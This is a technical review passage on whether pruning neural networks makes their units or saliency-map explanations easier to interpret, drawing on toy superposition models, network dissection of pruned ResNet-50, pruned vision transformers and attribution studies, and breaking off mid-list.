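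A simpler network can be easier to understand in a sense that has little to do with its units. Frankle and Bau write that pruning focuses attention on the network's most important components, which is an efficiency effect. Zhang's pruned vision transformer had more modular weights, but its circuits were no smaller. Conversely, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time. This finding is about connections and does not require every unit to be monosemantic.

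Gao and colleagues give a better reason to expect improvement, but it applies to weight-sparse training. If a unit can read from and write to only a few places, spreading one concept over many places uses up scarce connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place. Pruning after training removes connections only once the features have formed, so any benefit depends on how dense training happened to arrange them.

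### The argument for harm

Elhage and colleagues did not study pruning, but their account of capacity supplies the main argument for harm:

1. The data contain more useful features than the network has units.
2. Pruning reduces the room available for them.
3. A network that is short of room packs its features more tightly instead of dropping some.

They explain packing by a trade-off. In a linear version of their toy model, where feature i has importance Iᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the loss behaves like

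L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it is zero when every direction has length 1. The second is the loss from interference, and it is zero when all directions are at right angles. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. A ReLU on the output changes this tradeoff because it turns negative false readings into zeros, which add no loss when only one feature is present. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, later proved upper and lower bounds on the error of such models that are tight when features are very rare.

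Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions each score 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and five features arranged in a pentagon each score ⅖. When features are packed efficiently, their scores add up to the number of dimensions. For the pentagon, the total is 5 × ⅖ = 2. If a layer of 100 units represents 200 features, the average feature gets half a dimension. If pruning removes 50 units and the layer keeps all 200 features, the average falls to a quarter, and interference rises.

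Language models plausibly have more features than units. Elhage and colleagues mention that these models contain information about people who presumably appear less than once in a million words or word fragments of text. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to count. A network with a narrow task may not have more features than units.

Deleting units removes dimensions. Unstructured pruning leaves the units in place, so the number of dimensions need not fall, but connections can also run short. Suppose three features must each keep exactly one nonzero weight and there are two units. At least one unit must then carry two features. If both weights into that unit are 1, it gives the same activation for either feature, and the readout cannot tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues saw networks with more connections avoid this by storing three features in two units as a kind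 of binary code, in which one feature activates both units. Such a code needs at least four nonzero weights. Adding a third unit solves the problem with the original three weights, because each feature can have its own unit.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on networks that had to detect eight clauses. Each clause had four on-off inputs and counted as present only when all four were on. A dense network with eight hidden units reached 78.7% accuracy. Kong and colleagues then split each unit in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves, and pruned further to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

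Their analysis explains why even a random split helps. A unit can confuse two clauses only if it reads all eight of their inputs. If each half-unit keeps an input with probability ½, it keeps all eight with probability 1/256. There are twice as many units, so the expected number of collisions falls to 2/256, or 1/128, of what it was. The drawback is that a unit keeps all four inputs of a given clause with probability only 1/16, so on average only one of 16 units can still read the whole clause. Some clauses will have no such unit, which probably partly explains why grouping by clause worked better.

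Having enough units makes it possible to separate features but does not guarantee it. If three features each kept one weight to a unit chosen at random from three, they would all land on different units only two times in nine. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic units can arise incidentally, even in networks with enough capacity to avoid them. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same work identifies training penalties that favour sparsity as one possible cause, so a method meant to separate features may sometimes put several in the same unit.

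Networks pack features instead of dropping them only under some conditions. In the toy models, whether a feature was packed or dropped depended on how rare and how important it was. If pruning makes a network drop features, the network represents fewer concepts, but its remaining units may not become more polysemantic. Packing also requires retraining. A network pruned in one shot and not retrained cannot rearrange its features, so it loses whatever the deleted weights carried.

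### Why sparse activations were not enough

If crowding causes polysemantic units, a natural remedy is to design a network in which only a few units can be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues tried this, and at first expected it to work but greatly reduce accuracy. They later called the approach "fundamentally non-viable" because they still found polysemantic units when only one unit could be active at a time.

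The cause is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which penalises the model more when it gave less probability to the word that came next. In Bricken and colleagues' example with four features, A to D, and a single on-off unit, this loss is lower when the unit fires for both A and B than when it fires for A alone. They add that models trained on squared error do not necessarily have this problem. SAEs use squared error, so the objection does not rule them out.

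The objection assumes a fixed number of units, and it is much weaker when connections are scarce and units are plentiful. In the example, a unit that fires for both A and B needs two incoming weights, one for each feature, and two outgoing weights, one for each word it predicts. Separate units for A and B also need four weights in total. With two units, the model predicts the right word for A and for B and fails only to distinguish C from D, so its average loss is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, half that of the polysemantic unit. If the model is allowed four weights but only one unit, the polysemantic solution still has the lower loss.

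This calculation depends on each feature arriving over its own connection. In a deep network, a single incoming weight may come from a unit that is already polysemantic. Even a wide network may have more features than units, in which case the argument for sharing units applies again. Gao and colleagues' finding that some but not all parts of a circuit keep a single meaning is consistent with this. Bricken and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't rule out improvement from sparse weights, but it gives good reason to doubt that sparse weights alone will make every unit monosemantic.

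Later evidence suggests that their verdict was too pessimistic even for activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and gave each layer 8,192 units, of which only eight could be active at a time. To score a unit, another language model described the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 further passages would activate it. The average accuracy over 100 units was 0.866, against 0.5 for random guessing. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same number of units scored 0.667, so width without sparsity improved the score little. However, children's stories need fewer features than general text, and some of the sparse model's units may still be polysemantic.

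Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a sparse layer into a dense one, and each dense unit then mixed the roles of about 150 sparse units. The capacity argument predicts this packing, which occurred here in a model trained on natural language. However, the packing resulted from changing the architecture rather than deleting weights.

### Lottery tickets in a network with known features

The toy examples above involve no real training, and the features of real networks are not known in advance. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) avoided both problems by training and pruning small networks on the same kind of clause detection as Kong and colleagues, where the features are known. A unit can detect a clause by having positive weights on all four of its inputs and a negative bias, so that it fires only when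 all four are on. They call this pattern of signs a code. Units that count against a clause use a different code, with one positive weight and three negative ones.

Their networks first mix the inputs in an embedding layer, as the earlier layers of a deep network would. The pruned layer receives only the mixtures, so we have to combine its weights with the embedding to see what a unit responds to. For example, suppose the embedding turns two inputs into s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂, and a unit computes 0.6s₁ + 0.5s₂. This equals 1.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the unit responds almost entirely to x₁. Deleting the smaller weight leaves 0.6s₁, which equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, so the unit now responds equally to both inputs. Deletion separated two features in the 30° example, but it mixes them here because the unit needed both weights to cancel x₂.

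In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, the effect of pruning depended heavily on what they did with the surviving weights. The trained dense network had an accuracy of 97.8%. Keeping only the largest quarter of the weights in the pruned layer, without retraining, destroyed some of the codes and cut accuracy to 72.5%. Bebchuk and Shavit then applied the same mask to the network's starting weights. This created many codes that the unmasked starting weights did not have, and accuracy was 85.6% before any retraining. Retraining the surviving weights added more codes and raised accuracy to 96.3%.

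Training also had to resolve the crowding of codes within units. When a code had nearly formed in a unit by chance, the unit was more likely to lose it if it already carried many others. In the run just described, one unit would have ended up with four codes, but one of them shifted to another unit during sparse retraining.

For a comparison of widths, Bebchuk and Shavit averaged over five random seeds and three kinds of embedding. The weight counts refer to the pruned layer, and the last column divides their count of codes by the number of units:

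| Network | Units | Nonzero weights | Accuracy | Codes | Codes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, dense | 16 | 256 | 70.7% | 46.3 | 2.9 |
| Wide, random connections | 32 | 256 | 73.6% | 97.8 | 3.1 |
| Wide, ticket rewound to the start | 32 | 256 | 76.7% | 106.9 | 3.3 |
| Wide, dense | 32 | 512 | 77.1% | 105.5 | 3.3 |
| Wide, pruned and fine-tuned | 32 | 256 | 79.0% | 118.6 | 3.7 |

The ticket has half the weights of the wide dense network, nearly the same accuracy and as many codes per unit, so pruning had no effect on this last measure. The ticket has more than twice as many codes as the narrow network, which has the same number of weights, but that gain comes with the extra units, and random connections provide most of it. Fine-tuning after pruning gives the most accurate network and the most codes per unit. Its units detect clauses more often but are slightly more polysemantic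 on average, so having more codes is not evidence that units are easier to understand.

Some features also moved between units. About 53% of the wide dense network's codes reappeared on the same unit in the ticket, compared with 20% when the connections were random. Bebchuk and Shavit found higher recovery when they counted codes that reappeared on any unit. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore show large changes even where the pruned network still detected the same clauses.

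Bebchuk and Shavit study networks that have at most a few hundred units and compute logical formulas. They do not claim that the same codes occur in other architectures, and they compare their study to a cancer treatment that works in mice.

### Where each hypothesis can hold

The effect of pruning on interpretability depends on which weights are removed, whether and how the network is retrained, and how many units it has to represent its features. The hypotheses that pruning has no effect on interpretability and that pruning improves it contradict each other if they are meant to cover all pruning, but each can be true at a different level of sparsity in the same network.

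A network with three features and three units can pass through all three outcomes. Suppose the first two features share two units at a 30° rotation, as before, and the third has its own unit, with a weight of 1. The other four of the nine weights have sizes around 0.02. Magnitude pruning removes those four first, and at 44% sparsity the outputs and units have barely changed. Pruning next removes the two weights of size 0.5, and at 67% sparsity, after retraining, every unit carries one feature. Each feature now depends on a single weight, so removing any further weight erases a feature and lowers accuracy. If the rotation had been 45°, the network might have gone straight from no effect to harm.

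Real networks don't go through such clean steps, because different layers and features can be in different situations at the same level of sparsity. The pruning procedure still gives some indication of what to expect. Interpretability is most likely to stay the same when pruning removes a moderate share of small weights and a short fine-tuning follows, since the surviving weights then hardly change. It is most likely to improve in weight-sparse training with many units. It is most likely to decline before accuracy does when pruning removes whole units from a layer whose features are already crowded and retraining packs those features into the remaining units.

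Removing whole units can also raise the share of units that match a concept, as it can raise a DCI score, without changing what any remaining unit represents. Frankle and Bau note that this could happen if the deleted filters were already unnecessary.

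## Whether single units in pruned image networks match human concepts

Frankle and Bau pruned an image classifier in steps and, after each step, counted how many of its units matched a human concept. These counts are their evidence that pruning leaves interpretability unchanged. They used network dissection, a method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), and the result is hard to interpret without the details of that method.

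### How network dissection scores a unit

The method needs images in which people have marked what each pixel shows. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one, Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each unit then goes through the same steps:

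1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations, its activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, over all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with it (the intersection) and the pixels that are marked, labelled or both (the union).
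5. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second. The ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as interpretable if that IoU is above a cut-off.

Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04, while Frankle and Bau used 0.05. Both are low. Suppose the collection has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, for a total of 10 million pixels. The unit marks 0.5% of them, or 50,000, and dogs cover 80,000. If 10,000 of the marked pixels show dogs, the union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 10,000 = 120,000, and the IoU is 10,000/120,000, or about 0.083. The unit then counts as a dog detector under either cut-off. If the overlap is 6,000 pixels, the IoU is 6,000/124,000, or about 0.048, and the unit counts as a dog detector only under the 0.04 cut-off.

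In the first case, four-fifths of the marked pixels show something other than dogs. If 9,000 of them show cars, and cars also cover 80,000 pixels, the IoU for cars is about 0.074. The unit matches both concepts, but only the better match is recorded, so it is classed as a dog detector and counts as interpretable in this sense even though it is polysemantic.

The method can also miss a perfect detector. If sky covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit that marks only sky has an IoU of at most 50,000/1,000,000, or 0.05, which does not exceed Frankle and Bau's cut-off. The method also misses a unit that detects something absent from Broden.

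Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to.

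In another experiment, they took the activations of the same 256 units, in a network trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. If the next layer reversed the rotation, the network would give exactly the same outputs. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. So the result of network dissection depends on whether features line up with units, even when the network's behaviour stays the same. If pruning turned rotated features back towards the units, as it does in the two-feature example of the previous section, the number of matched concepts should rise.

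### The count in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three different random initialisations. In each round of pruning, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, rewound the others and retrained. They scored the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find units that matched objects and scenes. All of these units remained after pruning because they removed individual weights rather than whole units.

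They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes. This must be a slip, because the procedure in the papers they cite removes the smallest weights, and a network that lost its largest weights in every round would hardly have kept its accuracy.

For eight rounds of pruning, until 16.8% of the weights remained, accuracy matched that of the dense network. The number of interpretable units and the number of distinct concepts they matched also held steady. Then all three measures began to fall. With about 10% of the weights left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and it dropped faster with further pruning. The pattern was the same for all three initialisations. The paper's abstract puts the turning point at more than 90% of the weights removed, which is a little too high, since a slow decline starts after 83%.

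Counts for objects and scenes fluctuated more than those for simpler concepts such as colours. Objects and scenes were also more likely to disappear at extreme sparsity, and Frankle and Bau suggest that losing them may cause the drop in accuracy. The counts cannot establish this, because a damaged network would probably lose both these concepts and accuracy even if one loss did not cause the other.

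The total number of interpretable units can stay steady even when many individual units change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. This means about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. The total had fallen only a little, so units that previously matched no concept must have replaced many of those that stopped matching one.

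It is hard to say how much of this turnover pruning caused. A dense network rewound to the same point and retrained might also end up with different concepts on some of its units, but Frankle and Bau did not report that comparison. The figures also come from the tenth round, when accuracy had begun to fall.

The steady total is good evidence against one form of the improvement hypothesis. The count had plenty of room to rise. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, the best of the architectures Bau and colleagues compared, only a small fraction of units had an IoU above 0.04 with any concept. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation considerably lowered the number of matches in AlexNet, and guessed that it lets features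 rotate away from the units more easily. So if pruning commonly reversed such rotations in real networks, ResNet-50 would have been a good place to see it.

The experiment provides much less evidence about weak responses. If pruning removes only a unit's weak response to a second feature, as in the earlier example of dog ears and tree bark, the unit's score stays the same. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that up to 37 units in a ResNet matched "airplane", and calls for ablation studies to find out what such units do.

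Frankle and Bau cautioned that other architectures, ordinary fine-tuning or the removal of whole filters could give different results. A little evidence about filters comes from an experiment that added them. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, many more units matched concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. A very wide layer might therefore lose some units without losing many concepts, though the experiment did not test pruning.

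### More matches before any retraining

A later experiment seems to contradict Frankle and Bau. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In each of eight stages, they trained the network, pruned 40% of the weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and scored the units before retraining. The share of interpretable units in the last group of layers rose as pruning progressed.

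The surviving weights all still had their starting values, so the zeros alone caused the difference. Khan and colleagues show several units that matched no concept after the first stage but matched a simple one, such as a colour, after the fourth. The number of units that matched textures fell.

Their explanation is that the choice of which weights to set to zero stores part of what the network learned. They cite earlier work which found that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training would have pushed towards zero, so setting them to zero at the start does some of the training in advance. Bebchuk and Shavit's later experiment supports this, because the mask alone created detectors among the untrained weights there too.

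But a unit may also become easier to name just because it has fewer inputs. Take an untrained unit that computes 0.6 × red − 0.5 × green + 0.4 × blue for each pixel, followed by a ReLU:

| Weight deleted | Red pixel | Blue pixel | White pixel | Easiest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | none |
| blue | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | red |
| red | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | blue |
| green | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | brightness, roughly |

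Any of the three deletions makes the unit easier to describe, even if training plays no part in choosing which one to make. Khan and colleagues scored units many layers away from the pixels, where the effect would be less direct. Still, the gain they saw was in colours and other simple concepts, as this explanation predicts. They could have separated the two explanations by scoring the same starting weights with the same number of zeros placed at random, but they report no such control.

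Khan and colleagues also used a different measure, CLIP-Dissect. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each Broden image fits each concept word. It then labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. The unit doesn't have to respond at the right place in the image. The number of units counted as interpretable also depends on a cut-off that the researchers choose, and Khan and colleagues note that a high enough cut-off leaves some layers with none. Their numbers therefore can't be compared with Frankle and Bau's.

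The two results are compatible because Frankle and Bau scored working networks that had been retrained, while Khan and colleagues scored networks whose remaining weights were still random. The change in Khan and colleagues' units is a real interpretability effect, but it is of little use to someone who wants to understand a working classifier unless the gain survives retraining. The case study doesn't show whether it does, because it gives counts only for the rewound networks.

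Counts also vary for reasons unrelated to pruning. Khan and colleagues report 544 ± 41 interpretable units for dense ResNet-50s trained on scenes. Adding a training penalty meant to make units cover more concepts raised the count in ResNet-18 from 106 to 148 but lowered it in ResNet-50 from 544 to 361. Accuracy rose slightly in both, so the count can fall while a network gets better at its task.

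### An automated score on pruned GoogLeNet

*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which, unlike the two measures above, doesn't start from a list of concepts. For each unit, the method takes one set of images that activate the unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly, then measures how closely new images of both kinds resemble each set. The score is high if visual resemblance is enough to tell which of the new images will activate the unit strongly. The method needs no human judges.

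Von Rad and Seuffert pruned GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, in three ways: by removing single weights, whole filters, or the input channels of filters. With 60% of the weights removed through input channels, the retrained network reached 72.3% accuracy. To check whether this was just the effect of longer training, they trained the unpruned network for 50 more passes through the data, and it reached 72.1%.

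The interpretability score had almost no relation to the share of weights removed. The correlation was 0.092, so a straight-line trend would account for less than 1% of the variation. This is consistent with what Frankle and Bau found using a different architecture and measure. But a near-zero correlation doesn't rule out an effect, because a score that rose under light pruning and fell under heavy pruning could also produce one. The paper's introduction suggests, based on the score, that pruned networks might become more interpretable, but its abstract and results report no significant relationship.

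The more serious problem is that units scored high even in some pruned networks that classified images no better than chance. These networks had not been retrained and got about 0.1% of images right, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert argue that these scores are not necessarily wrong, because a network that mostly distinguishes colours could be nearly useless as a classifier even though anyone could predict which images will activate its units. Khan and colleagues' rewound networks may be another example.

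The score also fails for the last layer of GoogLeNet, which should score highest but scored low in every network. This layer has one unit per class, so the images that activate the goldfish unit most should mainly show goldfish, and new goldfish pictures should be easy to assign to it. In three pruned and retrained networks, von Rad and Seuffert also found no significant correlation between how accurately the network recognised each class and the score of that class's unit. One possible reason is that pictures of one class can look very different from each other, while pictures that share a colour look alike. If so, the score favours simple units over units that represent objects.

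Human judgments would be a better standard, and they exist for dense networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) published more than 130,000 responses from people asked to interpret single units, partly so that others could develop automatic scores. It also found that units active on fewer inputs were no easier for people to interpret. Even if pruning made units respond more rarely, that alone would be no reason to expect them to be easier to interpret.

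### Pruned vision transformers and the missing control

These three studies used convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s, and nobody seems to have repeated Frankle and Bau's count on a newer architecture. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) and *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) mainly examine maps of which pixels matter for a decision and do not score single units against concepts. The most recent unit-level evidence is Zhang's work on circuits in a pruned vision transformer, discussed earlier in this report.

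Zhang measured how well units separate image classes. For each class, Zhang used gradients to estimate which 50 units in the last block would change the network's score for that class the most if removed. Choosing units this way partly answers the objection that a unit matching a concept may play no role in the network. Zhang then measured each unit's discriminability and label entropy. Discriminability, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, is the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image outside the class does. For units that count as evidence against the class, it is the probability that the class image activates the unit less. Label entropy measures how evenly the unit's activation is spread over the 1,000 classes, so lower values mean a more selective unit.

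After pruning, Zhang trained the networks further on labelled images to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same extra training:

| Network | Accuracy | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense network | 83.7% | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Dense, with the extra training | 81.6% | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% sparsity | 80.3% | 0.796 | 3.25 |
| Wanda, 70% sparsity | 80.4% | 0.791 | 3.39 |
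| Wanda, 90% sparsity | 61.5% | 0.774 | 3.80 |

The extra training causes the whole drop in discriminability, from 0.853 to about 0.79. Without the second row, pruning would appear to make units less selective, but the networks pruned to 70% score slightly better than the unpruned copy. A gentler version of the extra training, which kept accuracy at 83.0%, still lowered discriminability to 0.798.

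A unit that responded equally to about 25 classes and to no others would have an entropy of 3.23. For the network at 90% sparsity, the equivalent number of classes is about 45. Accuracy had fallen by 20 points at that sparsity, so this decline in selectivity also fits Frankle and Bau's pattern.

The small gain at 70% sparsity is not a reliable benefit of pruning. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered discriminability, and relative to the variation between classes the drop was about as large as the first network's gain. In earlier blocks of the first network, whether discriminability rose or fell depended on the block and the pruning method. The kind of retraining also mattered. When Zhang retrained a copy at 70% sparsity by distillation from the original dense network, its discriminability was 0.818, slightly below the original's 0.853. The original is the right comparison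 because distilling it into itself would leave it almost unchanged. With the same pruning method and sparsity, the other kind of retraining had made units slightly more selective.

Zhang also tested whether pruning concentrates the information about a class in fewer units, using small classifiers to recognise a class from only the most informative units in a block. In the early blocks, the best single unit scored 0.766 after pruning to 70% with Wanda and 0.782 in the unpruned copy, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. With eight units, the scores were 0.880 and 0.884. The scores in the late blocks did not change. If pruning had given each class its own unit, the single-unit score should have gone up.

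A unit can match a human concept without being selective for a class. A unit that responds only to wheels would be easy to understand and would match a Broden label, but it would be active for cars, buses, tractors and bicycles, so its label entropy would be fairly high. Pruning could therefore make a unit respond more selectively to wheels without improving its scores on Zhang's measures. To find out whether pruning makes units match concepts better, someone would have to run network dissection, or a test with human judges, on a pruned transformer and on an unpruned copy with the same extra training.

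## Whether pruned image classifiers give clearer explanations

One can ask why a classifier gave a particular answer even if nobody can interpret its units. Several studies have tested whether pruning makes explanations of such answers clearer, and some report that light pruning does. But these studies measure explanations of predictions, which can become simpler even if every unit stays as polysemantic as before.

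### What the explanations describe

A saliency map is a heat map that shows how much each pixel of an image influenced a prediction. The simplest method, vanilla gradients, computes how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages it over a series of images that runs from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies each average by the pixel's total change. Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer instead. It gives each channel k a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over the channel's activation map Fₖ, and then computes

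map = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖ)

Concept-based explanations name properties that a decision rests on, such as a striped wing, instead of marking pixels.

A saliency map does not show whether single units are monosemantic. In the two-feature network with a 30° rotation described earlier, the first output always equals x₁, so its gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The gradient is the same after pruning and retraining give each feature its own unit. Integrated gradients must, by design, produce the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, a requirement that *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's axioms.

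Grad-CAM uses activations, but if someone rotates a layer's channels and the next layer undoes the rotation, the weights αₖ rotate too and the weighted sum of activations stays the same. The rotation that removed most concept matches in Bau and colleagues' experiment would therefore leave that layer's Grad-CAM maps unchanged.

### Sparser maps

The clearest report of improvement comes from *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, which tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The method removed the smallest individual weights across the whole network, reset the others to their starting values and retrained. This is unstructured pruning, although the paper's conclusion calls it structured. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% from 0 to 70% sparsity, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the results.

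The study measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index. If v₁ to v_d are the absolute values of the d pixels, sorted from smallest to largest, and V is their sum, then

G = 1 − (2/V) Σₖ vₖ(d − k + ½)/d

The index is 0 when all pixels matter equally and close to 1 when a single pixel accounts for everything. To measure faithfulness, the study used a procedure called ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance, fills the gaps with neutral values and records how fast accuracy falls. A steeper fall counts as a more faithful map. The best sparsity level depended on both the measure and the type of map:

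| Measure | Vanilla gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | about 10% | about 20% |
| Faithfulness | about 20% | 50–70% |
| Visual clarity | up to 30% | 10–30% |

The integrated gradients maps scored as most faithful at the pruning levels where they had begun to look noisy again. The study does not mention repeated training runs at any level, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these peaks.

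Suwal and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, compared pruning with adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered slightly to increase its error. Earlier work had found that this makes saliency maps clearer, but it is expensive and can reduce accuracy. They trained VGG-16 classifiers on American traffic signs (LISA) and German ones (GTSRB). They removed about 20% of single weights or 10% in whole structures, either before or after training. The table gives the change in the Gini index relative to an ordinary network, as a range over the three gradient methods and, for pruning, all its variants:

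| Training | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −0.05 to −0.03 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| Pruned before training | −0.25 to −0.04 | −0.04 to 0 |
| Pruned after training | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0 |

Pruning never raised the Gini index by more than 0.01 here, and adversarial training raised it more on the German signs. Pruning a ResNet-18 trained on LISA also changed the index only slightly, by between −0.02 and +0.03. Suwal and colleagues still conclude that pruning makes maps more comprehensible, because the pruned networks' maps followed the outlines of objects more closely in their example images. They acknowledge that such visual judgments are biased. They also expected pruning to help by making gradients smaller, but shrinking every value by the same factor leaves the Gini index unchanged.

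Even a real rise in the index can leave a classifier as hard to understand as before. Suppose a score is 0.9 × cat ear + 0.5 × car wheel + 0.1 × grass − 0.1 × sky. The Gini index of the four gradients is about 0.44. Deleting the two small weights raises it to 0.57, but the score still mixes ears and wheels in the same proportions. The map becomes sparser only because fewer inputs have a path to the output. In a deep convolutional network, each pixel reaches the output by many paths, so removing a tenth of the weights seldom cuts a pixel off. This may be why the traffic-sign maps hardly changed.

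### More faithful maps, or more fragile classifiers

Suwal and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from the ROAD test. On LISA, removing the pixels marked as important generally reduced accuracy faster in the pruned VGG-16 networks than in the ordinary one. However, the LISA networks also differed in overall accuracy, with the ordinary VGG-16 reaching 97.6% and the pruned versions between 91.3% and 95.4%. On GTSRB, the curves for pruned and ordinary networks overlapped. The ordinary ResNet-18 had an almost flat curve, which Suwal and colleagues take to mean that its maps were unfaithful.

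A flat ROAD curve can also mean that the classifier still works when pixels are missing. Suppose a dense classifier recognises a fish whenever 1.0 × body + 0.9 × water exceeds 0.8, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its gradient map correctly ranks the body first, but removing the body leaves a score of 0.9, so the classifier still recognises the fish. If pruning deletes the connection to the water, the map still ranks the body first, but removing the body now makes the classifier fail. The pruned classifier therefore has a steeper ROAD curve, although the two maps are equally accurate.

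The pruned classifier in this example relies on fewer cues, so its predictions are easier to explain, but it will now miss a fish whose body is hidden. Removing the same number of pixels at random would help distinguish the classifier's fragility from the explanation's faithfulness, but neither study reports that comparison.

In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025) found no gain in faithfulness on harder tasks. They pruned networks that label the objects in a scene and estimate depth or the angles of surfaces, then scored Grad-CAM maps by removing whole patches of the image in order of importance. Removing single weights barely changed the scores up to 90% sparsity. Structured pruning lowered the scores at high sparsity, roughly along with accuracy. They tested no sparsity below 50%, so their results do not rule out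 a gain from lighter pruning.

At very high sparsity, a map can fail even though the units are still active. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two convolutional networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions by four methods, up to 95% sparsity, with three random seeds. The first method was magnitude pruning and the second was random. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to choose the weights. SNIP, for example, scores a weight by its size times the gradient of the error with respect to it. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the shares of near-zero values in the layer that Grad-CAM reads were:

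| Network at 95% sparsity | Gradients near zero | Activations near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, for comparison | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% |

After magnitude pruning, nearly all activations were above the near-zero threshold, but changing any of them hardly affected the class score. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by the gradients of that score, so its maps became faint or diffuse. A degraded map therefore does not show that features have disappeared from the layer.

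Khalid and colleagues say that SNIP and GraSP preserve explanations better because they use gradients. But they also note that those networks trained on the medical images after pruning, while the other two kinds were not retrained. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of which weights were pruned from the effect of retraining. Khalid and colleagues also distinguish stability, the overlap between the pruned and dense networks' maps, from faithfulness. Under SNIP, stability fell as sparsity rose while faithfulness stayed fairly steady, so a pruned network's map can differ from the dense network's and still describe the pruned network accurately.

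### Whether the maps look right

Another way to score a map is to compare it with hand-drawn outlines of objects. Cassano and colleagues pruned two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, removing the smallest 20% of weights in each round and retraining without resetting the others. Their first score is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the outline. Their second takes the map's top-ranked pixels, as many as the outline contains, and measures the share that fall inside it.

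They looked for "sweet spots", sparsity levels at which both accuracy and the map scores improved:

- ResNet-18 had one at 15% sparsity.
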